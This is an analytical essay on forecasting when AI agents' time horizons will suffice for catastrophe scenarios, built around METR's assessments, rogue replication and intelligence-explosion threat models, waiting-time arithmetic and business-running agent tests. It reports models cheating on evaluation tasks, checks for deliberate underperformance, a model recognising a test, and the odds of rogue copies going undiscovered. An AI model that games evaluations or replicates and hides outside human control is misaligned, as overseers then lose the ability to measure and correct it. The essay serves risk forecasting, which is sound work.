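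Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate therefore deserves more weight than a company's own claim, but less than a result whose data anyone can examine.

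This finding does not justify halving the 3.6-month doubling time. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was 1.4 times instead of 1.9, and the November horizon measurements already include models from the faster year. According to Faisal, those measurements show the exponential trend continuing. The assessment is better evidence for a ratio below 1, or for the three-month fast case, than for an immediate drop to a doubling time under two months.

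#### How much faster researchers must be working

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that doubling overall progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, reasons in three steps:

1. Progress comes from more training compute (the computing power used to train models) and from better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the total.
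2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output is proportional to $\sqrt{\text{labour}\times\text{compute}}$. To raise output two to three times with the same computing power, labour has to rise four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's guess for today is about ten times.

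Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's guess. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them, as METR's earlier developer trial showed. Lines of code per engineer per day is a more objective measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that it was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

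Cotra also notes that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. She thinks the company has already crossed it. She says that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

#### A faster pace or an accelerating one

Tom Davidson, who studies the possibility of an intelligence explosion, separates two conclusions that people might draw from METR's assessment. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. The second conclusion depends on a feedback loop, which Davidson divides into three links:

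| Link in the loop | Davidson's view after the assessment |
|---|---|
| Better models supply more research labour | Much stronger than he had thought |
| More labour produces more total research effort | Stronger, but a shortage of computing power could still limit it |
| More research effort produces better models | Slightly stronger |

Davidson thinks the results rule out the view that extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra computing power, since progress has already roughly doubled. They don't rule out computing power imposing that limit a little later. Some improvements may also show up only in larger training runs, although METR foresaw no bottlenecks.

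In the formula, a strong loop keeps the ratio below 1, while a weak loop shortens the doubling time once and growth then continues steadily at the new pace. With a weak loop, Davidson still expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster. A scenario a few doublings away would then arrive much sooner, even without an intelligence explosion.

There is also a dispute about whether AI's help caused the speed-up. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of short posts, responded to METR's assessment with a different explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Each company has therefore had one twofold speed-up, and Anthropic's may have come from adopting the same training method later.

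That explanation fits the smaller acceleration METR found across all developers and is compatible with METR's view that something other than AI helped start the speed-up. It conflicts with METR's guess about why the speed-up has continued, but METR's reasons for that guess are redacted. If nostalgebraist is right, the industry's doubling time already reflects most of the gain, and $r$ should be close to 1.

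### The case for a slowdown

Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards success. Reinforcement learning at first used a small share of training compute, so companies could scale it up very quickly. If it uses a tenth of a company's training compute and grows tenfold a year while total training compute grows 3.5-fold, it would take up the whole budget in a little over two years. After that, it could grow no faster than the total. Any gains from its rising share would stop well before it took up the whole budget.

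Before 2024, training compute and time horizons both grew about three- to fourfold a year, or doubled every six to eight months. A seven-month doubling time is therefore a natural slow case for horizons once reinforcement learning has no room left to grow. Horizons could grow even more slowly if compute growth slows, and after about 2030, continuing to increase compute at the old rate would cost trillions of dollars. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expect growth in both training compute and human research staff to slow, but they add that AI's own contribution could make up for the slowdown.

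Individual jumps may also be temporary. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, considers whether Anthropic trained the model with more compute than the company's own trend would suggest. If so, later models could return to a slower pace. But the evidence for extra compute is thin, because the analysis's speculative estimate is in line with the longer industry trend.

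The timing of a slowdown matters as much as its size. If the doubling time rises to seven months only in December 2027, horizons still reach a work month in mid-July 2027, and they reach a work year in April 2029 instead of March 2030. Agents also keep the gains they made before a slowdown. Two years of doubling every 3.6 months leave horizons about nine times as long as two years of doubling every seven months.

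### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, combines several of these effects in one model. The model's main milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The model's horizon-based version first sets the time horizon that an automated coder would need. It then estimates the effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods) that corresponds to that horizon. Finally, it projects when AI companies will reach that amount, accounting for the help they get from AI. This separates how fast effective compute grows from how much each increase lengthens the horizon, which a plain trend line combines.

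AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because it assumed AI would help less before that point. A few months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) returned towards earlier dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, cut the 80%-success time horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one, and his median date for that coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

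The effect of such a change depends on the shape of the trend. The table uses the simple formula, not the AI Futures Model, and adds the usual 2.3 doublings for 80% success.

| Shape | One year at 80% | Three years at 80% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 80% as long | Early March 2028 | End of March 2028 | 1 month |
| Constant doubling time | Late April 2029 | Mid-October 2029 | 6 months |
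| Each doubling takes 20% longer | Late October 2031 | Mid-December 2033 | 26 months |

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe two problems as huge weaknesses of the horizon method. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is, which alone can lead to vastly different dates.

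Their preferred alternative in August 2026 was to extrapolate coding uplift, $U$, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. If $U-1$ doubles every $D_U$ months, then

$$\text{wait} = D_U\,\log_2\frac{U_{\text{required}}-1}{U_{\text{today}}-1}$$

Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling every five months and a required uplift of 20. That is 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. The required uplift is easier to estimate than the required horizon, but today's uplift is hard to measure, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. Lifland and colleagues also built a version from AI companies' revenue, and were surprised that all three methods gave similar dates.

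| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | Median for the automated coder | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they technically can. The ranges start within a few months of each other but end four decades apart. The disagreement is mostly about what happens if automation doesn't come soon.

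METR's assessment then changed the group's forecasts within three months. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that it implies AI is speeding up progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. At that milestone, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

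A company that no longer needs human researchers presumably no longer needs human coders either, so the new forecasts also imply earlier dates for the automated coder than Halstead and Lifland gave in August. The supporting calculations differ considerably. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the model runs that matched METR's acceleration, the median was February 2027. Extending the uplift reported by Anthropic's staff gave a date of mid-2028. Several of the calculations rely on the same METR assessment, so their agreement on 2027 is weaker evidence than it looks.

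### Resampled ranges and what they leave out

Another way to express uncertainty is to calculate a range of dates directly from the past data. Malo, Yu and Qiu did this with METR's time horizons in *The Customer Is the Builder*, an October 2026 paper on whether companies will build their own software instead of buying it. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the leading models' horizons and extended it to estimate when horizons would reach a workday, a work week, a work month and a 2,000-hour work year. They then repeated the calculation on 10,000 random samples of the models and reported the 5th to 95th percentile range of the resulting dates.

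For models since 2023, the estimated doubling time is 129 days, with a 95% interval of 102 to 154 days. Starting from 40 hours in December 2026, the time horizon would reach a work month between early July and mid-October 2027, and a work year between early July 2028 and late April 2029. The work-year range spans less than ten months, but the different trend shapes gave work-year dates more than two years apart.

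The range includes no uncertainty about the shape of the trend, because every resample fits a straight line. The slopes differ, but each line has a constant doubling time that continues forever. Malo and colleagues say their ranges also leave out the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks. Resampling the models can't reveal an error they all share, such as human times that are consistently too short.

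The data end with a model released in April 2026, and the fit excludes models with horizons above 16 hours, where METR's older task suite is unreliable. Malo and colleagues call their dates an extrapolation, not a forecast. They also fitted the trend to models released before February 2025 and compared it with later results, but that only tests how well the earlier trend held up. A forecaster can use the range of dates to represent uncertainty in the slope, but should then repeat the calculation with other trend shapes and starting horizons.

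### How earlier forecasts have fared

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the time-horizon measure in March 2025, when agents still couldn't reliably handle fairly simple office work such as remote executive assistance. The best measured horizon was 59 minutes, for a model released in February 2025. A horizon of one work month was 7.4 doublings away, and at seven months per doubling, the central estimate for reaching it was mid-2029.

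That estimate now looks about two years too late. The same trend would have given a horizon of about eight hours in November 2026, compared with the reported 40 hours. The change of task suite may explain part of the gap.

Kwa and colleagues had noticed in 2025 that growth might have sped up to a doubling every three to five months, although only six models supported this. A four-month doubling time would have given a date of August 2027, close to today's estimate. Relying on the longer record was more cautious but produced the larger error in this case. Still, six models were a weak basis for a forecast, and doubling times of three to five months would have given dates from the start of 2027 to March 2028.

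Cotra's January 2026 forecast was also off, but by less. Her median was a time horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year. Within two months she judged that much too conservative, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Her new guess was over 100 hours for software tasks like METR's.

Compared with the reported figure of 40 hours, the January median was 0.7 doublings too low and the March guess was at least 1.3 doublings too high, so the revision made the forecast worse. That judgement could change, because models released since METR's measurements may have longer horizons, and METR's old and new task suites may not be fully comparable. Still, one surprising model with a very uncertain horizon was weak evidence for such a large revision.

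The AI 2027 scenario, by contrast, at first overestimated the pace of progress. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress during 2025 had gone about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and they later raised this to about 75%. By November, the group estimated that the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario. A forecaster who had moved every date later in February would have had to make many of them earlier again by November.

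METR's central estimate and Cotra's two guesses were wrong by roughly one to two doublings for each year forecast ahead. Three errors are too few for a reliable rule, but they give a rough margin of error for a new forecast. The 1,280-hour planning stage is 18 months away at the central doubling time, so an error at that rate would move its date by five to eleven months in either direction.

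## Adding the time that work cannot shorten

The trend gives a capability date, when agents become able to do a scenario's work. The completion date, when they could have finished that work, comes later because any project includes time spent waiting. A supplier may take three weeks to deliver, or a customer a month to reply. Time horizons exclude this waiting because METR counts only active hours.

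Safeguards should be ready by the capability date, because the scenario could begin then. The harm could follow as soon as the completion date, and people would have the time between the two dates to notice and respond.

### What more or faster agents can speed up

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses that they would speed up biology about tenfold, making 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that they could make 100 years of progress in one.

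Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, constraints set by people, and the laws of physics. In a catastrophe forecast, slow processes and slow people add waiting time. Missing data and unpredictable systems are more likely to make a stage fail, so I would include them in that stage's probability of success.

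The table sorts the waiting in a scenario by its source.

| Source of waiting | Do more agents shorten it? | Do faster agents shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments and physical processes | Only if the experiments can run side by side | Only the thinking between experiments |
| Deliveries and construction | Slightly, by finding quicker suppliers | Hardly |
| Other people's decisions | Yes, if any of many people will do | Hardly |
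| Computing capacity | No, since more agents need more computers | No, since speed also uses capacity |
| Delays chosen to avoid notice | No, since more activity is easier to spot | No |

The total time for sequential experiments is the length of each round multiplied by the number of rounds. Amodei thinks some rounds are unavoidable because researchers can't deduce every result in advance. If a project needs four six-week rounds, and each depends on the one before, the rounds take 24 weeks however many agents work on them. Agents that designed better experiments might need only two rounds, saving 12 weeks, while agents that just worked faster would save a few days between rounds.

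People's decisions can take longer than the physical process they concern. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks they arguably should have done so in about two. That seven-month difference is almost two doublings of the time horizon at the current pace. Amodei assumes the AI respects the law and so accepts such delays. A forecaster can't assume that of the agents in a catastrophe scenario, and should check which waiting times in law-abiding projects are legal requirements before copying them.

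Computing capacity depends partly on money. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that customers can run Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 2.5 times its normal speed for double the price. An agent that can't afford more computing power has to wait until it has earned the money. METR foresaw no bottlenecks in AI research at Anthropic, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't use it to estimate how long a shortage of computing power would delay anything.

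Several commenters on Amodei's essay thought he treated the limits as too firm. One asked how anybody could be confident that there was no way around a bottleneck when AI could put many times more intellectual labour into it than civilisation has spent on any subject so far. Another argued that humanlike robots alone would make real-world experiments at least ten times faster than working through people. Amodei partly agrees, and expects AI to find ways around many of the limits over time, for example by learning from cells in a dish what now requires live animals.

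But the first agents able to carry out a scenario won't have that much labour available, and today's robots still fail at many ordinary household tasks. I would use present-day waiting times for any date in the next year or two, and add a case with shorter waits for later dates.

### The sum

If the stages have to happen one after another, the time from start to finish is

$$T=\sum_i\left(\frac{W_i}{s}+L_i\right)$$

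Here $W_i$ is the human working time of stage $i$, $s$ is how many times faster the agents work than people do, and $L_i$ is the waiting time in that stage.

Suppose a scenario takes 1,000 working hours plus eight weeks of waiting, and the agents work ten times as fast as people. The agents need 100 hours for the work, or about 4 days around the clock, and the wait brings their total to 60 days. A person working 40 hours a week would need 25 weeks for the work and 33 weeks for the whole project. The wait therefore reduces the agents' advantage in calendar time from a factor of 42 to about four.

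Once a scenario includes a lot of waiting, the agents' exact speed hardly matters. Agents a hundred times as fast as people would save less than four more days. This helps because the evidence on speed is imprecise. METR says only that agents are usually much faster than people when they succeed. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*, a security company's test of coding agents, reports that the median time per task fell from 7.2 minutes with Fable 5.1 to 1.9 minutes with Fable 5.2. Anthropic says the newer model produces text at most 30% faster, so most of the drop must have another cause, such as taking fewer steps. The model may also have saved time by recalling solutions from its training data, since Endor Labs threw out 63 solutions for that reason.

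This sum includes all the work, not only the longest stretch, which sets the required horizon. Copies of the agent can share the parts that can be divided. In the earlier example of a 2,000-hour program, an agent working at ten times human speed would do the lead engineer's 100 hours of work in 10 hours. Twenty copies could write the rest, 1,900 hours of work, in about 10 more hours. One copy would need about eight days for that part.

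#### When a failure means waiting again

The sum assumes that every stage works the first time. If the agent learns that an attempt has failed only at the end of the wait, it has to repeat the wait as well as the work. With a chance of success $p$ on each independent attempt, the average time becomes

$$\frac{W/s+L}{p}$$

The 60-day project then takes 75 days on average at an 80% success rate, 120 days at 50%, and almost nine months at 23%. An agent with enough money could avoid most of the delay from retries by starting several attempts at once. That helps less if the attempts all fail for the same reason, which is common when an agent repeats one task.

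A low success rate causes much less delay in a stage with quick feedback. An agent can fail to install a program five times in an afternoon, but five failures in a stage with an eight-week wait would take 40 weeks.

#### Starting before the last skill arrives

Adding the total time to the latest capability date can give a completion date that is too late, because agents may be able to start the early stages before they can do the later ones. If $C_i$ is the capability date for stage $i$, the date on which that stage finishes is

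$$F_i=\max(F_{i-1},\,C_i)+\frac{W_i}{s}+L_i$$

Suppose a scenario starts with six months of construction, which agents can organise from mid-July 2027, and ends with a planning stage that they can do only from early June 2028. The construction finishes in mid-January 2028, so it does not delay the planning stage. A forecaster who added six months to the June date would predict a date six months too late.

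This works only if the agents improve along the way. The trend describes a series of new models, but a copy that has left its developer's control stays as capable as it was when it left, unless it can improve itself or switch to a newer model. For rogue replication, it is safer to assume that one model must carry out every stage, so all the waiting time comes after the latest capability date.

### Whether a long project demands more ability

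A pause makes an agent's task harder only because circumstances can change before it resumes. Prices may change, a supplier may close, and notes that were accurate in October may be wrong by December. The agent itself can resume after eight weeks with exactly the same text to work from, whereas a person would have forgotten a good deal.

Slow feedback also makes it harder to train models for this kind of work. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm, such as in choosing a research direction. Agents have presumably had much less practice judging a plan by its results two months later than judging a program by whether it runs. The penalty for messiness already covers slow feedback, so a forecaster who has applied it would count slow feedback twice by lengthening the required horizon again here.

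The longer the agents take, the more likely somebody is to discover them. If the risk of discovery is 1% a day, they have a 96% chance of getting through four days of work unnoticed but only a 55% chance of getting through the full 60 days. For an even chance of going unnoticed for three years, the daily risk would have to be about 1 in 1,600. I would treat the risk of discovery as a separate probability, because extra skill at the work doesn't necessarily make agents harder to notice.

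A September experiment gives some idea of how quickly conspicuous agents attract attention. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), each of seven agents had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Email providers blocked one of them for sending too many messages. Another sent so much spam to job seekers that a recipient started a public thread about it. These agents weren't trying to hide, so the result is a poor guide to how quickly people would notice agents that were. But an agent that hides by contacting fewer people will probably find fewer customers.

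### Simulated years and real weeks

The best-known tests of agents over long periods have them run a business. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company that has since built most tests of this kind.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a simulated year. The agent finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and some suppliers try to cheat. The run ends if the agent fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

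In late September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average final balance, at $15,515. A run involves 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the models write 60 to 100 million tokens (word fragments). The best models still used their tools at a steady rate all year and showed no sign of getting worse, which is fairly strong evidence that agents don't inevitably lose track of what they are doing over a long project.

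They are worse at the business itself. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary page for the test, cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, four times Astra's balance. The best score has been rising almost linearly, by about $822 a month, and at that rate it would take almost five more years to reach $63,000. I wouldn't put much weight on that date, because the $63,000 is an estimate rather than a person's result in the test, and money is a poor substitute for a time horizon.

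Newer models also do not always run a shop better. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports average earnings of $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, less than the $11,182 for the older Opus 5. GPT-6 Sol made $14,428 and cost $104 a run, compared with $810 a run for Astra. According to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, Fable 5.2 came only 12th. It recognised the test because the paper about it was in its training data, and it treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap. It also placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. Its score may therefore understate how well it would do in a real business.

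The simulation also removes waiting time. An agent can order stock and see it arrive a few steps later, so a simulated year measures how well the agent keeps track of a long series of decisions. If each message would take a person two minutes, which is only a guess, the year contains 100 to 200 hours of human work, or about one work month.

#### Real businesses

Agents have done much worse with real customers. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published on 5 December, had Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each devise and start five real businesses. According to Faisal (2026), *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, each business had $1,000, a bank account and a web host, and the agents had to deliver within 24 hours and could not contact strangers to find customers.

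| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even before counting the cost of running the models. Astra came first because it spent very little and sold nothing. It interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away customers who wanted to pay. Fable's products included permit reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes, but it spent heavily on advertising. It turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, and Faisal puts the usual figure for human-run businesses at about 4%.

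The losses are partly due to the short length of the test. Few new businesses run by people would make a profit in 77 hours either, because customers take time to hear about a product and come back for more. Without people running businesses under the same rules for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the losses came from a lack of ability and how much from a lack of time. The conversion rate is better evidence of a gap in ability, though 12 sales are a small sample.

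The agents in Bottleneck Labs' test earned nothing in 72 hours and spent about $2,800 on running the models. Almost all of them chose to sleep for most of that time, one for more than 40 hours straight. The sum is based on an agent working around the clock, which an agent like these would not do. Sleeping half the time would stretch the 4 days of work in the example to 8, a small delay compared with the 8 weeks of waiting, though it matters more if the agent is paying rent on computers while it sleeps.

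There is less evidence from longer periods. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarises a reporter's account of a real shop that had no customers and was losing money fast. It also describes an AI-run vending machine that went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated it into giving away its whole stock. The longer a business stays open, the more time people have to find such weaknesses.

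These tests suggest changing the first stage of the rogue replication scenario. The illustrative 32 hours covered one paid project, including finding the client, and Fable's 11 sales show that agents can already find paying customers for small jobs. But copies that have to pay for their own computers must earn more than they spend. How long they take to reach that point depends largely on customers, so a forecaster should estimate it in weeks or months of calendar time as well as in working hours.

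### When waiting changes a forecast

The wait can be converted into doublings of the time horizon. The last column of the table shows how large an error in the required horizon would move the date by as much as the wait does, if horizons double every 3.6 months.

| Waiting time | Doublings, at 3.6 months each | Doublings, at 7 months each | Equivalent error in the required horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
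| Eight weeks | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.4 times |
| Nine months | 2.5 | 1.3 | 5.7 times |
| Three years | 10 | 5.1 | 1,000 times |

A 60-day wait is smaller than the error in almost every other step. The central capability date for the planning stage of rogue replication, including the penalty for messy work, was early June 2028. The wait in the example would move completion to early August, whereas the messiness penalty alone moved the date by 11 months. A forecaster with limited time should spend only a few minutes estimating a wait this short, then return to refining the success rate or the doubling time.

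A fixed wait matters more when progress is faster, because the same eight weeks are a larger share of a shorter forecast. If the doubling time fell to one month, the time horizon would double almost twice in those eight weeks.

If a scenario needs a new factory or power station that takes three years to build, construction time affects the forecast more than anything else. Even if agents could start today, they couldn't finish before December 2029. A fourfold error in the estimate of working hours would move the capability date by about seven months. The forecaster would therefore learn more by asking a construction firm whether three years is realistic, and by finding out whether the agents could use an existing facility.

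## A published assessment followed from start to finish

METR used much of this method in November 2025 to judge the risk from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, though it ran the calculation in the opposite direction. Instead of starting from a required horizon and looking for a date, METR fixed the period at six months, projected the longest horizon OpenAI's models might reach by then, and asked whether that would be enough for either of two threat models:

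- **AI research sped up more than tenfold.** AI makes researchers over ten times as fast as they would be with no AI help, or sets off a rapid intelligence explosion in some other way.
- **Rogue replication.** AI agents sustain and copy themselves outside human control, as in the example used so far.

METR thinks an AI takeover is unlikely while AI systems can do neither. Both could happen before a company releases a model, so the assessment was mostly about what OpenAI might build next. METR's earlier assessment of GPT-5 had covered further improvements no larger than the step from o3 to GPT-5. METR later judged this definition circular, because it described future models by the ability METR was trying to predict. METR therefore switched to a period of calendar time.

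### The measured horizon

On the Time Horizon 1 suite, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 30 minutes. The 50% figure fell between the values predicted by seven-month and four-month doubling times, so METR judged the model to be on trend. If the model had been far above the trend, that would have been a reason not to extend the trend in the next step.

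METR then looked for ways the figure could be much too low. Some tasks were faulty. An automatic monitor also flagged 27 of 385 runs for possible cheating, and METR's reviewers confirmed 14 of them as cheating and marked them as failures.

| Scoring | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 2 h 42 min |
| Leaving out seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| Counting cheating as success | 3 h 50 min |
| Both changes | 5 h 15 min |

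Even the figure in the last row is less than twice the standard figure and below the top of the published interval. A projection that starts from the top of the interval therefore already covers these errors.

The model could also have failed tasks on purpose. METR checked 81 transcripts that showed the model's reasoning and found no sign of this, but described its evidence as weak. It also relied on assurances from OpenAI that it could not verify, including that the model's abilities were in line with the growth in training compute. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says this review was for confidentiality and did not change its conclusions.

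### The projection

METR projected the horizon in three steps:

1. It resampled its past results many times. Each sample gave a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a current horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
2. In each sample, it extended the horizon at that sample's growth rate, counting from 60 days before the model's release.
3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projected horizons, so that only one sample in 40 gave a longer one.

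Estimating the growth rate and the current horizon from the same sample links the two estimates, because a set of tasks that happens to suit recent models raises both.

The 60 days allow for unreleased models. If OpenAI already had an equally capable model two months before the release, its next models had a two-month head start. This lengthens the projected horizon by about 20% if horizons double every seven months, or 40% if they double every four. METR chose 60 days before OpenAI told it anything about its internal models.

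The worst case was a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, which is 2.3 doublings above the measured horizon. Growing that much in about seven months, including the allowance, would require one doubling every three months. If the model's true horizon was at the top of the interval, a doubling time of just under six months would give the same result. The worst case assumes a combination of the two, with a somewhat better model and somewhat faster growth than the central estimates.

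METR then rounded up to a ceiling of 20 hours, because it believed that most other ways of extending the trend would also stay below that figure. METR says that confidential information from OpenAI supported this ceiling. The ceiling does not account for breaks in the trend, such as an exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in compute.

The old suite probably couldn't have measured a horizon that long. To find its limit, METR imagined an agent that matched the best result from any real agent on each task. This agent's horizon was only about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. METR notes that picking the luckiest result on every task inflates both figures.

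### From 20 hours to a judgment

To show what a 20-hour horizon would leave out of reach, METR listed tasks that it thought would take an expert longer than that. Agents at the ceiling would have less than an even chance at each:

- rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it
- setting up a language model service that withstands hardware failures
- writing an efficient program that plays ultimate tic-tac-toe perfectly
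- making a program that says when and where to stargaze
- building a text-based adventure game to a specification

The first two were entirely hypothetical. METR did try the stargazing program and the adventure game, and two versions of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed all five attempts at each, as GPT-5 had.

METR also expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon, or five hours if the 50% horizon reached the ceiling. Even then, agents would fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks, such as building an expert player for a new board game.

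Its last argument was that agents do worse in real settings than on tests. Agents could solve hour-long programming problems yet make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. METR's developer trial had also found little or no benefit from AI, even on short tasks. METR therefore treated the projected horizon as a rough upper limit on what agents could do in practice.

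For AI research, METR added an argument about how long people spend checking AI's work. Suppose AI does a share $a$ of the work, and checking and correcting its output takes a fraction $r$ of the time a person would have needed to do that work. Then

$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{1}{(1-a)+a\,r}$$

For researchers to become ten times as fast, AI must do all of the work if $r$ is 10%, and about 95% of it if $r$ is 5%. METR thought that checking code in detail takes more than 10% of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. A tenfold speed-up would therefore require agents reliable enough to work with very little checking, and METR judged this unlikely within six months.

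For rogue replication, METR expected agents to need to carry out much more complex operations, much more reliably, because fraud investigators and the police would work against them. It judged this threat "very unlikely" over the same period.

### Whether the argument needed a required horizon

METR never gave a required horizon for either threat model, saying only that 20 hours was below what it considered necessary. Nobody had broken the scenarios into stages and timed each one. Of the five example tasks, only the language model service resembles a stage of rogue replication.

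A verdict limited to six months needs only a good reason to believe that the requirement is above the ceiling, not an exact figure for the requirement. For rogue replication, the illustrative hours used earlier mostly support METR. With the usual slope of 0.6, an agent with a 20-hour horizon would complete the 160-hour planning stage about 14% of the time, or 3% with the three-doubling penalty for messy work. But if the planning stage takes only 40 hours, the low estimate, and messiness makes no difference, the agent would succeed 35% of the time, which is too high to call success at this stage very unlikely. METR's verdict therefore depended heavily on its view that real settings are much harder than tests, which it supported with a few examples and one trial.

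A numerical requirement would also have let readers estimate how long the verdict would hold. If the requirement was 160 hours, METR's worst case was 3.6 doublings short of it in April 2026. At one doubling every three to six months, the worst case would reach it between early 2027 and early 2028. Without a number, readers knew that the danger was more than six months away, but not whether it was eight months or five years away.

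The missing number matters more now because the best public models reportedly have a horizon of about 40 hours, twice the 20-hour ceiling, so the argument that agents fall short of that ceiling no longer works. Anyone who still thinks rogue replication is out of reach has to say what horizon it requires or rely on other evidence.

### Checking the projection

METR measured the later models on Time Horizon 1.1, a newer task suite that tends to give recent models longer horizons. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 57 minutes when METR tested it on this suite. Multiplying the projected 13 hours 25 minutes by the same ratio gives nearly 20 hours, which is the fairer figure to compare with the later measurements.

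| OpenAI model | Released | 50% horizon on Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 3 h 57 min |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 h 34 min |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 6 h 30 min |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5 h 42 min |

The longest of these horizons is about a third of the adjusted worst case and close to what five months of growth would give at the long-run doubling time of 196 days. METR gets the same doubling time on the newer suite when it fills in the oldest models' results from the old suite.

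Cheating makes the comparison less certain. According to gentic.news, GPT-5.4's horizon would be 13 hours if METR counted cheating as success. That is still below the adjusted worst case, which would also be higher if cheating counted.

METR's results page, last updated in May, also gives no time horizon for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April. METR's projection was meant to cover unreleased models too, and the table doesn't show how capable OpenAI's internal models were in April. The best available substitute is GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR assessed on 26 June. Under the 60-day allowance, OpenAI could have had a model that good in late April.

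METR (2026) estimated Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours, when it counted cheating as failure. That is also within the adjusted worst case. But the estimate rises to 71 hours if METR discards the runs with cheating, and to more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considers none of the three figures robust, so Sol's results don't establish whether the projection held for OpenAI's internal models.

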